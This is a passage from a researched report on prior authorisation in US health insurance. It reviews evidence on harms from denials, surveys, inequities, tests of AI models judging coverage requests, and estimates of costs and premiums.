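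Other cancer studies show the same routes to harm, but have weaker designs. ASCO, the American cancer doctors' society, describes a study of 883 patients who waited a median of seven days for new cancer pills, with a quarter waiting more than 14. Waits were longer when the drug needed prior authorisation, but those drugs may also be harder for pharmacies to get. *The Patient Experience of Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* (Chino, Baez and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 178 cancer patients who had been through prior authorisation. Most of the delays they reported lasted at least two weeks, but the survey had no comparison group.

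Shin, Chino and colleagues (2024), in *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center*, looked at 206 denials of radiotherapy at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Insurers reversed most of them on appeal. In other cases doctors changed the treatment to satisfy the insurer, sometimes to a lower dose or a beam that fitted the tumour less closely. The study shows that denials can lead to worse treatment, but not how that treatment affected the patients' cancers. Memorial Sloan Kettering has a billing department that can fight denials, so patients at small clinics may fare worse.

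### Heart attacks and a refused cholesterol drug

The largest study with health outcomes concerns PCSK9 inhibitors, expensive injected drugs that lower cholesterol in people for whom the usual pills are not enough. Randomised trials had already shown that they prevent heart attacks. Myers, Farboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Access to Prescribed PCSK9 Inhibitors on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, identified 139,036 patients whose doctors prescribed one between 2015 and 2017. Insurers paid for the drug for 24% of them and rejected 61%. The other 15% were approved but never took up the drug.

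Myers and colleagues matched each of 32,639 patients whose claims were rejected with a patient of similar age, background and medical history whose claim was paid. The rejected group had 4.08 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 3.49 in the paid group. After adjustment, the rejected group's risk was 10% higher, with a range from 1% to 19%.

A gap that small could come from the way the study defined its groups. To count as "paid", a patient had to receive at least 168 days of the drug within a year. Someone who died in the second month could not qualify, so the paid group may have lost some of its sickest members before the comparison began. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this problem, known as immortal time bias. When they raised the requirement to 338 days, the excess risk grew to 16%. This increase could have occurred because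 more of the drug gives more protection or because the stricter definition adds more bias.

Patients who were approved for the drug but never collected it had a 12% higher risk than the paid group. Their average charge was $234 a month, compared with $103 for patients who took it. Going without the drug was about as dangerous whether the obstacle was the insurer or the price, as would be expected if the drug prevents heart attacks. But people who can't afford a drug, or don't collect it, may be less healthy in ways that don't appear in claims records.

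In Myers and colleagues' data, insurers rejected about 58% of patients with existing artery disease and about 58% of those with inherited high cholesterol, only slightly below the 61% for all patients. Yet all the measured harm was among patients with artery disease, who had 5.60 events per 100 patient-years if their claims were rejected and 4.70 if they were paid. Among patients without artery disease, the rejected group had slightly fewer events than the paid group (0.85 against 0.96), though the numbers are too small to rule out harm. Insurers could have saved money at much less risk by refusing mainly patients without artery disease. The claims did not include cholesterol results, however, so insurers may have had reasons that don't appear in the data.

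Refusing a drug can be cost-effective even when the refusal causes heart attacks. Taken at face value, the overall gap in event rates means that about 170 patients must take the drug for a year to prevent one event. At a hypothetical price of $6,000 a year, preventing one event costs about $1 million, or about $670,000 among patients with artery disease. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many of the events kill or disable people.

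The FH Foundation funded the study. It is a patient group for inherited high cholesterol and receives support from drug companies. Myers and colleagues say the companies had no part in the research.

North Carolina Medical Society's *Prior Authorization* (2025) argues that prior authorisation doesn't lower costs, on the grounds that diabetes patients whose plan refused a drug had nearly $2,000 more in other plan-paid costs than those whose plan approved it. Doctors' groups often cite this figure, but it is weak evidence for that claim. Plans choose whom to refuse, and if they refused more patients with other serious illnesses, those patients would have cost more with or without the drug. A plan that really lost $2,000 on each refusal could also see the loss in its own accounts and would have good reason to stop refusing.

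### When states and plans drop the requirement

Buprenorphine suppresses cravings and withdrawal in people addicted to opioids. Patients who stop taking it early are more likely to relapse, overdose and die, so if prior authorisation causes serious harm with any treatment, it should do so with this one. Many states and plans have stopped requiring approval for buprenorphine, and researchers have compared them with those that didn't.

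Mark, Parish and Zarkin (2020), in *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions*, found that when Medicare drug plans dropped prior authorisation for buprenorphine-naloxone, prescriptions per plan more than doubled, and when plans added it, prescriptions fell by about 60%. They estimated that dropping the requirement prevented 5.7 hospital admissions and 12.6 emergency visits per plan each year.

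They estimated the effect on hospital visits indirectly, by multiplying the extra prescriptions by the number of visits that each one seemed to prevent across all plans. Only 1.4 of the 12.6 emergency visits had a recorded link to substance use. Hospitals don't always record addiction, but a drug for addiction should mainly prevent visits related to it. Plans with more buprenorphine prescriptions probably had healthier members for other reasons too. The effect on prescriptions is much better supported than the effect on hospital visits.

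Results from Medicaid are mixed. Keshwani, Maguire and colleagues (2022), in *Buprenorphine Use Trends Following Removal of Prior Authorization Policies*, found that buprenorphine prescribing rose in Illinois after the state dropped prior authorisation, but saw no similar rise in California. Christine, Larochelle and colleagues (2023), in *Removal of Medicaid Prior Authorization Requirements and Buprenorphine Treatment*, compared six states that dropped the requirement with 17 that kept it and found almost no overall change. The margin of error runs from a 31% fall to a 41% rise, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. Prescriptions rose by about 40% in states where doctors had previously prescribed little buprenorphine.

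Hu, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *State Prior Authorization Prohibitions and Buprenorphine Retention Among Privately Insured Patients*, followed 22,946 privately insured people who started buprenorphine between 2015 and 2022, a period when 19 states banned prior authorisation for the drug. Only 30% of patients stayed on it for the recommended 180 days. The bans changed that share by 0.2 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 5.0 to a rise of 5.5. In one of their analyses, the share who stayed on it for 60 days was 5.4 points higher with the bans.

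This is the best evidence that dropping prior authorisation can make little difference, but it has two gaps. Hu and colleagues could not check whether insurers obeyed the bans. They also studied only people who had filled a first prescription, whereas Brot and colleagues' drug-plan study suggests that most of the lost use comes from patients who never get that far. (That study's own estimates of the effect on health were inconclusive.)

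### Harm that a refusal prevents

Unnecessary care can injure people. A heart catheter can cause bleeding or a stroke, a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, and a harmless spot on any scan can lead to a biopsy. Some refusals of buprenorphine also have a safety rationale. Mark and colleagues note that versions without added naloxone may be easier to abuse.

How much injury denials prevent depends on the service. Of 1,000 denials that stand, 133 would be wrongful at the rate the inspector general's auditors found in Medicare Advantage. If the refused procedure seriously injures 1% of patients, the denials prevent ten injuries. Leaving money aside, they do more good than harm as long as fewer than 7.5% of the 133 wrongly refused patients are seriously harmed by going without it. If the refused service injures only one patient in 10,000, as a simple scan might, that limit drops to 0.075%.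 The safety argument is therefore strong for back surgery and weak for MRI scans or walkers. The injury rates are invented, and the wrongful share surely differs between services. But an insurer that defends its whole list of restrictions on safety grounds would need to show figures like these for each service.

The natural experiments on dialysis ambulances, hospital stays and physical therapy found little sign that cutting care made patients' health worse, but averages can hide harm to a minority. If Medicare Advantage patients left nursing facilities earlier than similar people in traditional Medicare and returned to hospital no more often, that would suggest that the extra days did little for most patients. But suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients with shortened stays needed the days they lost. If the loss raised those patients' chance of returning to hospital from 20% to 30%, ten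 more people would go back, and the rate for the whole group would rise only from 20% to 21%. The comparison would not show this increase if people who choose private plans were slightly healthier to begin with. Shorter stays could therefore be safe on average even if the families suing UnitedHealth are right that their relatives were harmed.

Doctors see the harm prior authorisation does to patients far more clearly than the benefit. A patient who deteriorates while waiting for approval comes back to the clinic, but nobody can identify a patient who avoided a complication because treatment was refused.

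### What doctors say in surveys

Newspaper articles on prior authorisation often quote the annual survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States. For the latest survey, the AMA questioned 600 specialists and 400 primary care doctors in December 2025, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge*. The results below come from the AMA's *AMA survey* (May 2026) and Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026).

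| What doctors reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Prior authorisation delays necessary care | 95% |
| Patients abandon treatment because of it | 79% |
| It has led to a serious adverse event for a patient | 26% |
| – to a hospital admission | 20% |
| – to a life-threatening event, or treatment to prevent lasting damage | 22% |
| – to disability, permanent damage or death | 8% |
| Concerned that insurers' use of AI will increase denials | 60% |

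The often-quoted figure that 61% of doctors worry about AI comes from the previous survey, which the AMA ran in December 2024. Doctors seldom know whether software contributed to a denial, so the figure measures how they feel about AI and is weak evidence of its effect on denial rates.

In the American Medical Association's *2025 AMA prior authorization (PA) physician survey* (2026), 26% of doctors said the process had "ever" led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. The word "ever" sets no time period, so the rate of harm this implies depends on how far back the doctors were thinking. They handled about 40 requests a week, or some 2,000 a year. Assuming such events occur at random, 26% works out at about one event per 66,000 requests if the doctors were thinking back over ten years, and one per 6,600 if they had only the past year in mind. The true rate could lie outside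 that range if doctors never hear about some of the patients who come to harm, or if they blame prior authorisation for events that would have happened anyway.

The highest survey percentages combine mild answers with strong ones. In the American Medical Association's *2024 AMA prior authorization physician survey*, 82% of physicians said that prior authorisation at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment, but only 22% answered "often" or "always", while the other 60% answered "sometimes".

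The AMA drew the 2024 sample from an online panel of doctors and kept only those who complete prior authorisations in a typical week. That makes sense for a survey about the process, but it leaves out doctors who rarely deal with it. The published method gives no response rate. The AMA also campaigns against prior authorisation on behalf of members who do the paperwork unpaid. Still, doctors know how many hours their staff spend on forms, and a thousand of them are unlikely to have imagined the delays. They are much less able to judge what would have happened to a patient without the delay, and they have an obvious stake in the answer.

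Surveys of narrower groups have the same limits. *Patient Perspectives on Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* cites a survey of 730 radiation oncologists in which 92% reported delays and 30% reported adverse events, and treats these reports as doctors' perceptions.

When the AMA surveyed doctors on why they don't appeal denials, 59% said past experience told them they would lose, 52% said they lacked staff time, and 49% said the patient could not wait. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 81% of appealed denials in 2024, so many doctors are probably too pessimistic, though they may be right about the particular cases they drop.

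### What patients say

In a Commonwealth Fund survey described in Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*, about one in five working-age adults with private insurance said an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a relative in 2025. Of those with a prior authorisation denial, 41% said it delayed their care, and more than a quarter said their health problem worsened as a result.

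Patients in the poll judged for themselves whether the denial had made their health worse. Back pain and cancer can both worsen even with the best care, and people whose health declined are more likely to remember a refusal. If a third of those who blamed the denial were mistaken, the share harmed would still be about one in six. Medicare Advantage plans alone issue about four million denials a year. Their members are mostly older than the people surveyed, but a rate close to that would mean hundreds of thousands of patients whose condition worsened. The poll does not show how many of the denials were wrongful or how badly the patients fared.

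### Who gets refused and who fights back

Findings differ on whether insurers refuse some groups more often than others. Myers and colleagues found that insurers rejected the cholesterol drug more often for women, racial minorities and people on lower incomes. But in *How Prior Authorization Drives Inequality in Health Care*, Yaver surveyed 1,340 adults and found that 36% had been denied coverage at least once, with no pronounced differences between groups.

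Both findings can be true because Yaver asked people whether they had ever had a denial, while Myers and colleagues counted rejections per prescription. People with more money may see more doctors and request more care, so they can have as many denials over a lifetime even if insurers refuse a smaller share of their requests. Some patients also never learn why they did not get a treatment. The denial rate per request is the better measure for judging insurers' decisions.

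Denials also vary by type of insurance. In the study of rejected branded prescriptions, insurers eventually approved 60% for people in Medicare but 48% for people in Medicaid, and patients with several chronic illnesses were the most likely to wait. *Variation in medical claim denials* reports a similar gap in bills for doctors' services, with final denial rates of 7.4% in Medicaid and about 4% in both Medicare Advantage and employer or other commercial plans. Clinics and hospitals that serve the poor had the heaviest losses. These figures cover all refusals to pay, only some of which involve prior authorisation.

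The differences grow after the denial. Yaver found that less affluent patients were less likely to appeal, and that Black and Hispanic patients on Medicaid, and sicker patients in general, were the least likely to win. Patients who were less affluent, Black or Hispanic also put off care more often after a denial, sometimes including care the insurer had not refused. Most survey respondents guessed that insurers reverse fewer than 20% of denials. The real figure is about half, and those who guessed low were especially unlikely to appeal.

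Some denials that nobody appeals are correct. Klebanoff, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals*, note that doctors increasingly prescribe GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and cause weight loss, for uses that Medicare drug plans don't cover, and that plans have tightened their rules in response. A patient refused the drug for such a use has not been wrongly denied coverage, though the drug might still have helped.

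Differences in who appeals also distort what an insurer learns from its own records. A model trained on which denials patients overturned would mainly reflect the cases of people with money, time and a persistent doctor. If the insurer then adjusted its denial threshold to reduce successful appeals, wrongful denials would shift towards poorer and sicker patients, and the falling overturn rate would make this look like an improvement.

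## Controlled tests of the models and of the people who review their output

Insurers' records don't mark which decisions were wrongful, so researchers can instead test a model on requests whose correct answers they worked out beforehand. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, partly because the researchers drew the correct answers from very different sources.

### Requests with a missing fact

South Korea's national health insurance publishes detailed rules on which cancer drugs it pays for. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) turned the rules for 74 treatments into 222 invented cases. For each treatment, one patient met every condition, one clearly failed a condition, and one had a file missing a fact the rules required. Three cancer specialists and an insurance review nurse checked the answers.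 They agreed on 95% and settled the rest by discussion.

Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI read the official rules and judged each case. They got 78% to 89% right. They recognised at least 93% of the eligible patients and 86% of the ineligible ones, but only 45% to 70% of the incomplete files.

Nearly all the wrong decisions were approvals. Across the six models' 1,332 answers, the published figures imply between 196 and 208 wrongful approvals and between 8 and 20 wrongful refusals. The wrongful approvals usually came from treating a missing fact as if it were in the patient's favour. The models did worst on uterine cancer, where one treatment has up to 11 conditions, and identified only 17% of the incomplete files for that cancer. They often missed conditions in a subheading or a footnote. Telling them to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

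These results suggest that a language model has no built-in tendency to deny requests. But an insurer loses money on each wrongful approval, so it has a reason to instruct the model to treat a missing fact as grounds for denial. The test cases were also tidy lists of facts, unlike real files, and newer models have since replaced all six.

### Anterior's test of its own software

Anterior makes software that compares a patient's records with the insurer's guideline and recommends either approval or review by a person, never denial. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, who all work for Anterior, compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real requests.

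| | Nurse approved | Nurse sent the request for further review |
|---|---|---|
| **Software recommended approval** | 2,901 | 230 |
| **Software recommended review** | 203 | 3,832 |

The software disagreed with the nurses on 6.0% of the 7,166 requests. By the nurses' standard, it wrongly approved 3.2% of all requests and needlessly sent 2.8%, or 203, to review. A needless review delays care but does not refuse it. If later reviewers denied 15% of those 203 requests, the same denial rate as for necessary requests in the earlier invented example, about 30 of the 7,166 would end as wrongful denials. The nurses decided after the software had, so if they could see its recommendation, they may have agreed with it in some cases out of deference.

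Selvaraj and colleagues mainly wanted to check whether the software makes more errors for some groups of patients. They argue that comparing approval rates would be misleading because medical need differs between groups, so they compared error rates. These were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and differed just as little by age and type of insurance. The result for race is inconclusive because 87% of the files did not record it and only 164 patients were identifiably non-white.

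Two features of the method make the test easy to pass. Selvaraj and colleagues decided in advance that a gap of up to five percentage points would not matter, but with an overall error rate of 6%, one group could have nearly twice the error rate of another within that limit. They also added the two kinds of error together, so both groups could have the same error rate even if the software sent too many poor patients to review and approved too many rich ones.

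### Identical patients of different race and income

Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for bias. They told it to act as an insurer's reviewer for invented patients with tongue cancer and to approve one of two ways to rebuild the tongue: a free flap, which moves living tissue from the forearm, or a cheaper skin graft. Across 19,900 simulated decisions, the patients were medically identical and differed only in details such as age, race, postcode and drug use.

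Among 30-year-old men, the model approved the flap for 73% of Asian patients, 60% of white patients and 30% of Black patients. Its explanations never mentioned race. This pattern did not hold when the description gave social status as well as race. The model then approved the flap for 57% of high-status Black patients and 24% of high-status white patients.

Wu and colleagues had deliberately left out the facts about the tumour that a surgeon would use to choose. When they added those facts and said that the flap was expected to give better results, approval rose to at least 98% for every combination of race with age, sex or social status. It stayed lower for people who drank heavily (77%) or used illegal drugs (60%). The original cases had no correct answer, so the test can't give a rate of wrongful denials. The results suggest that files with little detail are a source of unfairness, which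 matters because small practices tend to send less detailed files.

### Whole cases from start to finish

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates an insurer in which a model checks the plan's policy, does the work of the nurse and the physician, and issues the decision. The model can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 41% of attempts at the 25 review cases. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of attempts, but it passed all three attempts on only 12% of cases, so the outcome of a request could change from one run to the next.

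An attempt counted as a failure if the model reached the right decision but skipped a required step or wrote a poor note, so these percentages are not the share of correct decisions. Across all task types in the test, errors of medical judgment caused 35% of failures and misread policies caused 13%. In 23% of failures, the model never took a required final step. When one GPT-5.5 agent played the doctor's office and another played the insurer, none of the 23 cases passed, mostly because the insurer's agent never completed the physician's decision.

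Newer models do better on the patient's side of the process, although the tasks are different. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested models as patient advocates in 47 simulations based on real cases. Claude Opus 5 got the patient everything required in 82% of attempts, but it did this and also followed the rules, such as asking for consent before sharing records, in only 53% of attempts. An insurer that checked only final decisions would miss such failures.

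### The problem of the answer key

Chen and colleagues could choose the right answers because they invented the cases. For real requests, the easiest answer key to obtain is the insurer's past decisions, which can contain many errors. In the inspector general's audit of Medicare Advantage, 13.3% of denials were wrongful. If a developer tested models against 1,000 such denials, a model that repeated every one would score 100%, and a model that judged every request correctly would score only 87% because it would disagree with the insurer on the 133 wrongful denials.

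Mello and colleagues make this argument about training as well as scoring, because a model that learns from past decisions treats old denials as "true" signals that the care was inappropriate. They also describe how the error can reinforce itself. A tool that predicts which appeals will succeed learns from the insurer's past appeal decisions, so if the insurer has rejected good appeals, the tool will rate similar ones as unlikely to succeed, which gives the insurer a reason to keep denying them. Some tools also learn from which outputs staff accept, so a hurried reviewer who accepts a wrong summary trains the model to treat that summary as correct.

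Published models that predict denials show how such scores can mislead. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports a test on 139,615 items from doctors' bills, of which the insurer had denied 46,101. Among the 20% that the model rated riskiest, the insurer had denied 83%. Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, report a score of 80% for their model's warnings on artificial data. These forecasts of the insurer's decisions are what a doctor's office needs if it wants to fix its bills before sending them. But if the insurer used the same model to decide claims, the 83% would measure only how closely the model matched the insurer's own past decisions.

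The threshold effect in the earlier invented example also appears in the real bill data. Flagging 30% of items instead of 20% adds about 14,000 items. The insurer had paid 47% of these, compared with 17% of the items already flagged.

Asking an expert to decide again is better, but experts disagree. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* describes a model trained on about 45,000 past decisions on whether to authorise specialist referrals. To test it, reviewers judged 1,750 other referrals afresh and agreed with one another on 79.8%. If two reviewers make mistakes independently and equally often, that level of agreement means each is wrong about 11% of the time. A perfect model scored against either reviewer would then appear wrong in 11% of cases. For the same reason, Anterior's 6% disagreement with its nurses can't be read as a 6% error rate,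 though nurses applying a written guideline may be more consistent.

Independent appeal reviewers have no stake in the insurer's savings, so their decisions are a more neutral standard for judging a model's accuracy. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, used 73,987 summaries of independent appeals from New York and California to train models that predict whether a reviewer will overturn a denial. The most accurate model was right 74% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 53% of the time, no better than always guessing that the denial would stand.

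Gartner warns against using these predictions to decide what *should* happen to an appeal. The data cover only patients whose cases reached outside review, mostly people over 50 with commercial insurance, and past outcomes contain biases that the model can't correct. Gartner chose to predict reviewers' decisions because the data could not support a model of which denials deserve to be overturned.

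### How a diagnosis code can hide the risk

A model can also match a correct answer key and still lead to a wrongful denial, if the key records the wrong thing. Humpherys and Jones show how with the hypothetical chest-discomfort patient described earlier. The doctor wants a CT scan of the blood vessels, and the insurer's rule is to pay if the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is at least 2%. A model gives the following chances for the cause:

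| Cause | Chance that the patient has it | Risk of death or cardiac arrest if so | Expected events per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or rib pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Blocked heart artery | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **55.7** |

The patient's risk is 5.6%, well above the 2% threshold, so the insurer should pay. But the diagnosis code on the request form is for reflux, the most likely diagnosis. Software that reads only the code uses the 0.1% risk for people with reflux and refuses the request.

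Reflux may well be the right label, so a test of the model's accuracy would count this patient as a success. But it is a mistake to assign a patient who probably has reflux the same risk as one who certainly has it. A vague code such as "chest pain" avoids the false reassurance but still leaves out the 5.6%.

The insurer can avoid the mistake without the full list of causes. If the office reports only the two harmless causes but adds that there is a 30% chance that the cause is something else, and the other possible causes carry risks between 10% and 50%, the patient's total risk must be between 3.1% and 15.1%, which meets the rule even at the lower end.

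The numbers are illustrative, and many insurers' guidelines list findings and earlier treatments rather than set a limit on risk. The problem is most serious for systems that match codes, such as Cigna's PxDx. Software that reads the doctor's notes could recover the other possible causes if the doctor wrote them down and the software does not reduce them to a single label again.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

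Insurers' main safeguard against these errors is the clinician who must sign a denial. Stanford Health Policy reports the concern that these clinicians lack the time, expertise and incentives to overrule a recommendation. Experiments show that doctors reading medical images sometimes accept wrong advice from a machine and sometimes reject correct advice.

Humpherys and Jones cite a mammography experiment in which suggestions presented as coming from AI influenced radiologists' readings even when the suggestions were wrong. In *Impact of interaction between an artificial intelligence endoscopic support system and endoscopists*, doctors looking for stomach tumours found 64% of them unaided and 82% with the software's help, with no increase in false alarms. The software alone found 91%, so the doctors probably dismissed some of its correct warnings. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*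 (2025), a survey of the field, also notes that users of medical software sometimes accept its output too readily and sometimes ignore it.

Insurance reviewers probably correct fewer of a model's errors than these doctors did. A radiologist looks at the same image as the software, whereas a reviewer working from a model's summary sees only what the summary includes. If it omits a patient's failed physiotherapy, nothing in it looks wrong. Doctors reading images in an experiment also have no employer that profits from a particular answer, as an insurer can from a denial. On the other hand, coverage rules are written down, so a reviewer who opens the file can check a recommendation against them, which is easier than judging a faint shadow on a scan.

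Reviewers' ability to catch errors therefore depends largely on how much time they have. Selvaraj and colleagues write that records often run to hundreds of pages and that a trained reviewer can need tens of minutes for one case. A former eviCore reviewer described having four minutes per case, which would allow 1.2 seconds a page for a 200-page record. Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds for the whole case. At that speed, a reviewer can catch an error only if it is obvious from the summary.

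A second model is not a dependable substitute. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* describes two AI agents that judged whether doctors had been right to order blood cultures (tests for infection). When the first agent was told that it was judging doctors' orders, it consistently agreed with them. When the second was told that the first might be wrong, it reversed nearly every judgment. With neutral wording, the pair still rejected 23% of the appropriate orders and accepted 64% of the inappropriate ones. Changing the wording of the instructions affected the judgments much as changing a threshold would, and an insurer could do it just as easily.

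Insurers could measure how much their own reviewers defer to the model. They would take requests that independent clinicians have already judged, attach a wrong recommendation to some, add them all to the normal queue, and count how many of the wrong recommendations the reviewers correct. A few hundred such requests would be enough. Insurers could also give half of the reviewers the full file without the model's summary, which would test a proposal by Mello and colleagues that professionals judge complex requests without one.

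### Approving refused requests at random

Even a perfect answer key shows only whether a denial broke the rules. To learn what patients lose, an insurer could approve a small random share of the requests its reviewers have decided to refuse, then follow the patients in both groups. Because approval would be random, any later difference in health or spending could be attributed to the refusals. For scans, the approved requests would also show how often a refused scan would have found something.

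Some patients in the refused group would appeal and win. The analysis should still count them as refused, because otherwise the most determined patients would drop out of the comparison. Counting them this way would measure the effect of a denial under the existing appeals system.

The experiment doesn't have to be large if the harm is common. Suppose refusals raise the share of patients who go into hospital within three months from 10% to 12%. Approving about 2,000 requests that would otherwise be refused, and comparing them with 20,000 ordinary refusals, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3,000 each, the approvals would cost $6 million. The trial would reverse about one in 2,000 of a year's Medicare Advantage denials. Detecting a rise in deaths from 1% to 1.2% would take about 22,000 approvals, at a cost of about $65 million.

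But most refused patients may not have needed the care, and including them lowers the average harm measured. If 13.3% of the denials are wrongful and only those do harm, a rise of two points overall means a rise of 15 points among the wrongly refused. The experiment could easily miss a smaller but still serious harm. An insurer could reduce this problem by randomising only the requests it began to refuse when it last tightened its threshold. Those refusals are more likely to be wrongful, and they are the ones it would undo by reversing the change.

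This trial would only add treatment that the patient's own doctor has already recommended, and everyone else would get the decision they would have got anyway, so it avoids the usual ethical concern about withholding treatment. Some of the approved care could be harmful, so the insurer should leave out requests that its reviewers refused because the procedure looked dangerous. It should also leave out any request that a reviewer believes meets the rules, since the plan owes that care to the patient. Patients should be asked for consent to the follow-up, and an outside board should be able to stop the trial if the refused group does clearly worse.

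Insurers have a less principled reason to hesitate, because a finding of harm could be used against them in court. Medicare could start without a new trial. During the months when Innovaccer approved every advance request in Ohio, some patients got care that a reviewer would have refused. Medicare could run the finished software on those old requests, have clinicians review the ones it flags, and use its own billing records to compare those patients with similar people whom Innovaccer refused later. The comparison would not be randomised, but it would use approvals that have already happened.

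## National estimates of savings, premiums and paperwork

Until someone runs such a trial, the national debate relies on estimates by actuaries, government budget analysts and trade groups. These estimates measure different things, and insurers' associations paid for several of the largest.

### The quarter of spending that is waste

The most quoted estimate is that about 25% of US health spending, or $760 billion to $935 billion a year, is waste. It comes from a 2019 review of earlier research, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. The lead author, William Shrank, was then chief medical officer of the insurer Humana, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Study finds a quarter of all U.S. health spending is wasteful* (2019).

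Prior authorisation cannot reduce most of that waste. Low-value care accounts for $76 billion to $101 billion, or about a tenth of the waste and 2% to 3% of all health spending. Excessive prices account for more than $230 billion, and administrative complexity, which prior authorisation adds to, accounts for $266 billion. Shrank's team estimated that measures backed by published evidence could save $13 billion to $29 billion a year on low-value care. They found no studies of measures to reduce administrative complexity. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) now puts the waste from that complexity at about $350 billion a year.

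The 25% also doesn't measure what prior authorisation saves, because it counts the waste that remains with prior authorisation in place. A large amount of remaining waste could mean that insurers should review more care, or that reviewing care doesn't remove much waste.

### Premiums without prior authorisation

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of insurers, paid the actuarial firm Milliman to estimate what would happen to premiums if prior authorisation ended. Busch and Muller (2023), in *Potential Impacts on Commercial Costs and Premiums*, started from the claims of people with employer or individual coverage. They worked out how much of the spending, *X*, was on services that insurers review, and assumed that denials had already removed a share *e* of what it would otherwise have been. Without prior authorisation, spending would then rise by

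$$\frac{X}{1-e}-X$$

Insurers in the model pay $46.21 per member per month for specialty drugs that need approval. If the approval requirement reduces this spending by 20% (*e* = 20%), ending it adds $11.55 per member per month.

Busch and Muller used published denial rates to set their middle estimates of *e* at 20% for drugs and 10% for other care. Insurers review about 41% of drug spending. For other care, they modelled a narrow list covering 9% of spending and a broad one covering 26%. In their model, premiums rose by 3.3% with the narrow list and 4.8% with the broad one, or $43 billion to $63 billion a year nationwide. With lower and higher values of *e*, the rise ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%, or roughly $20 billion to $125 billion a year for the same number of people.

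A denial rate is an odd measure of savings because it doesn't count the cost of whatever the patient gets instead, such as physiotherapy in place of back surgery, or the requests that prior authorisation deters. Busch and Muller acknowledge both problems and expect them to offset each other at least partly.

The model's 20% assumption for drugs may be about right, but by coincidence. In Brot and colleagues' study of Medicare drug plans, prior authorisation cut spending on a restricted drug by 21.9%, but most of that fall probably came from requests that were never made. Drugs account for about two-thirds of the increase under the broad list. Scans and surgery make up most of the rest, and the natural experiments offer no comparable check on the 10% assumed for them.

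The premium figures also include insurers' overhead and profit. Busch and Muller assumed that claims make up 85% of premiums, so every extra $85 of care adds $15 for overhead and profit. This markup accounts for $6 billion to $9 billion of the national total, even though insurers would no longer have to pay people to review requests. Without the markup, the averted spending is $37 billion to $54 billion.

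Another Milliman study, funded by the Massachusetts Association of Health Plans, gives much higher figures. Agency Checklists (2023) reports an increase of about $600 to $1,500 per member a year in commercial premiums, and $270 to $1,100 per person in what the state pays Medicaid plans. The national study's full range is about $110 to $700 per member. Massachusetts's high costs are probably not enough to explain the gap, so the result seems to depend heavily on the assumptions.

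### Why a $16 billion bill came to cost nothing

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how bills would change federal spending. In 2022 it assessed a bill that would have let Medicare Advantage plans keep using prior authorisation but required them to accept requests electronically, publish their denial rates, and answer urgent requests within 24 hours and others within seven days. *CBO’s Estimate of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of H.R. 3173* (2022) put the cost at $16.2 billion over ten years, peaking at $2.7 billion in 2028.

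CBO expected patients to use more services under the new requirements. Plans would add the cost to their bids, the prices at which they offer to cover Medicare patients, and Medicare would pay them more. Plans could still have refused any service that failed their criteria, so if CBO was right, some of their savings come from slow or opaque decisions rather than from finding unnecessary care.

An informal estimate in March 2023 lowered the bill's projected cost to $10 billion, according to ASTRO's *Prior Auth’s new price tag, more work ahead* (2023). By May 2024 the estimate was zero. HAP's *Good News on Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization Bill* (2024) attributes the change to a federal rule issued that year, which already imposed some of the bill's requirements. CBO compares a bill with existing law, so its estimate excludes spending that a rule has already caused. ASNC's *New cost estimate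 improves chances for prior authorization legislation* adds that House members had also revised some of the costlier provisions.

The drop to zero is therefore not evidence that faster decisions are free. Nor is it evidence that the original $16.2 billion would have been wasted, because CBO counts what the government pays, not how the extra care affects patients. A House committee unanimously approved the latest version of the bill, which would start no earlier than 2029, in July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *House committee advances bipartisan bill to streamline Medicare Advantage prior authorization*.

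### What the paperwork costs

A common estimate, repeated in Awesome Capital's *What to Expect for Prior Authorization in 2026* (2026), is that prior authorisation costs the health system $35 billion a year. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New Economic Liberties Report Calls for Federal and State Bans* (2026) gives $32.7 billion. The group campaigns against prior authorisation, and the groups that funded the premium estimates have an interest in keeping it.

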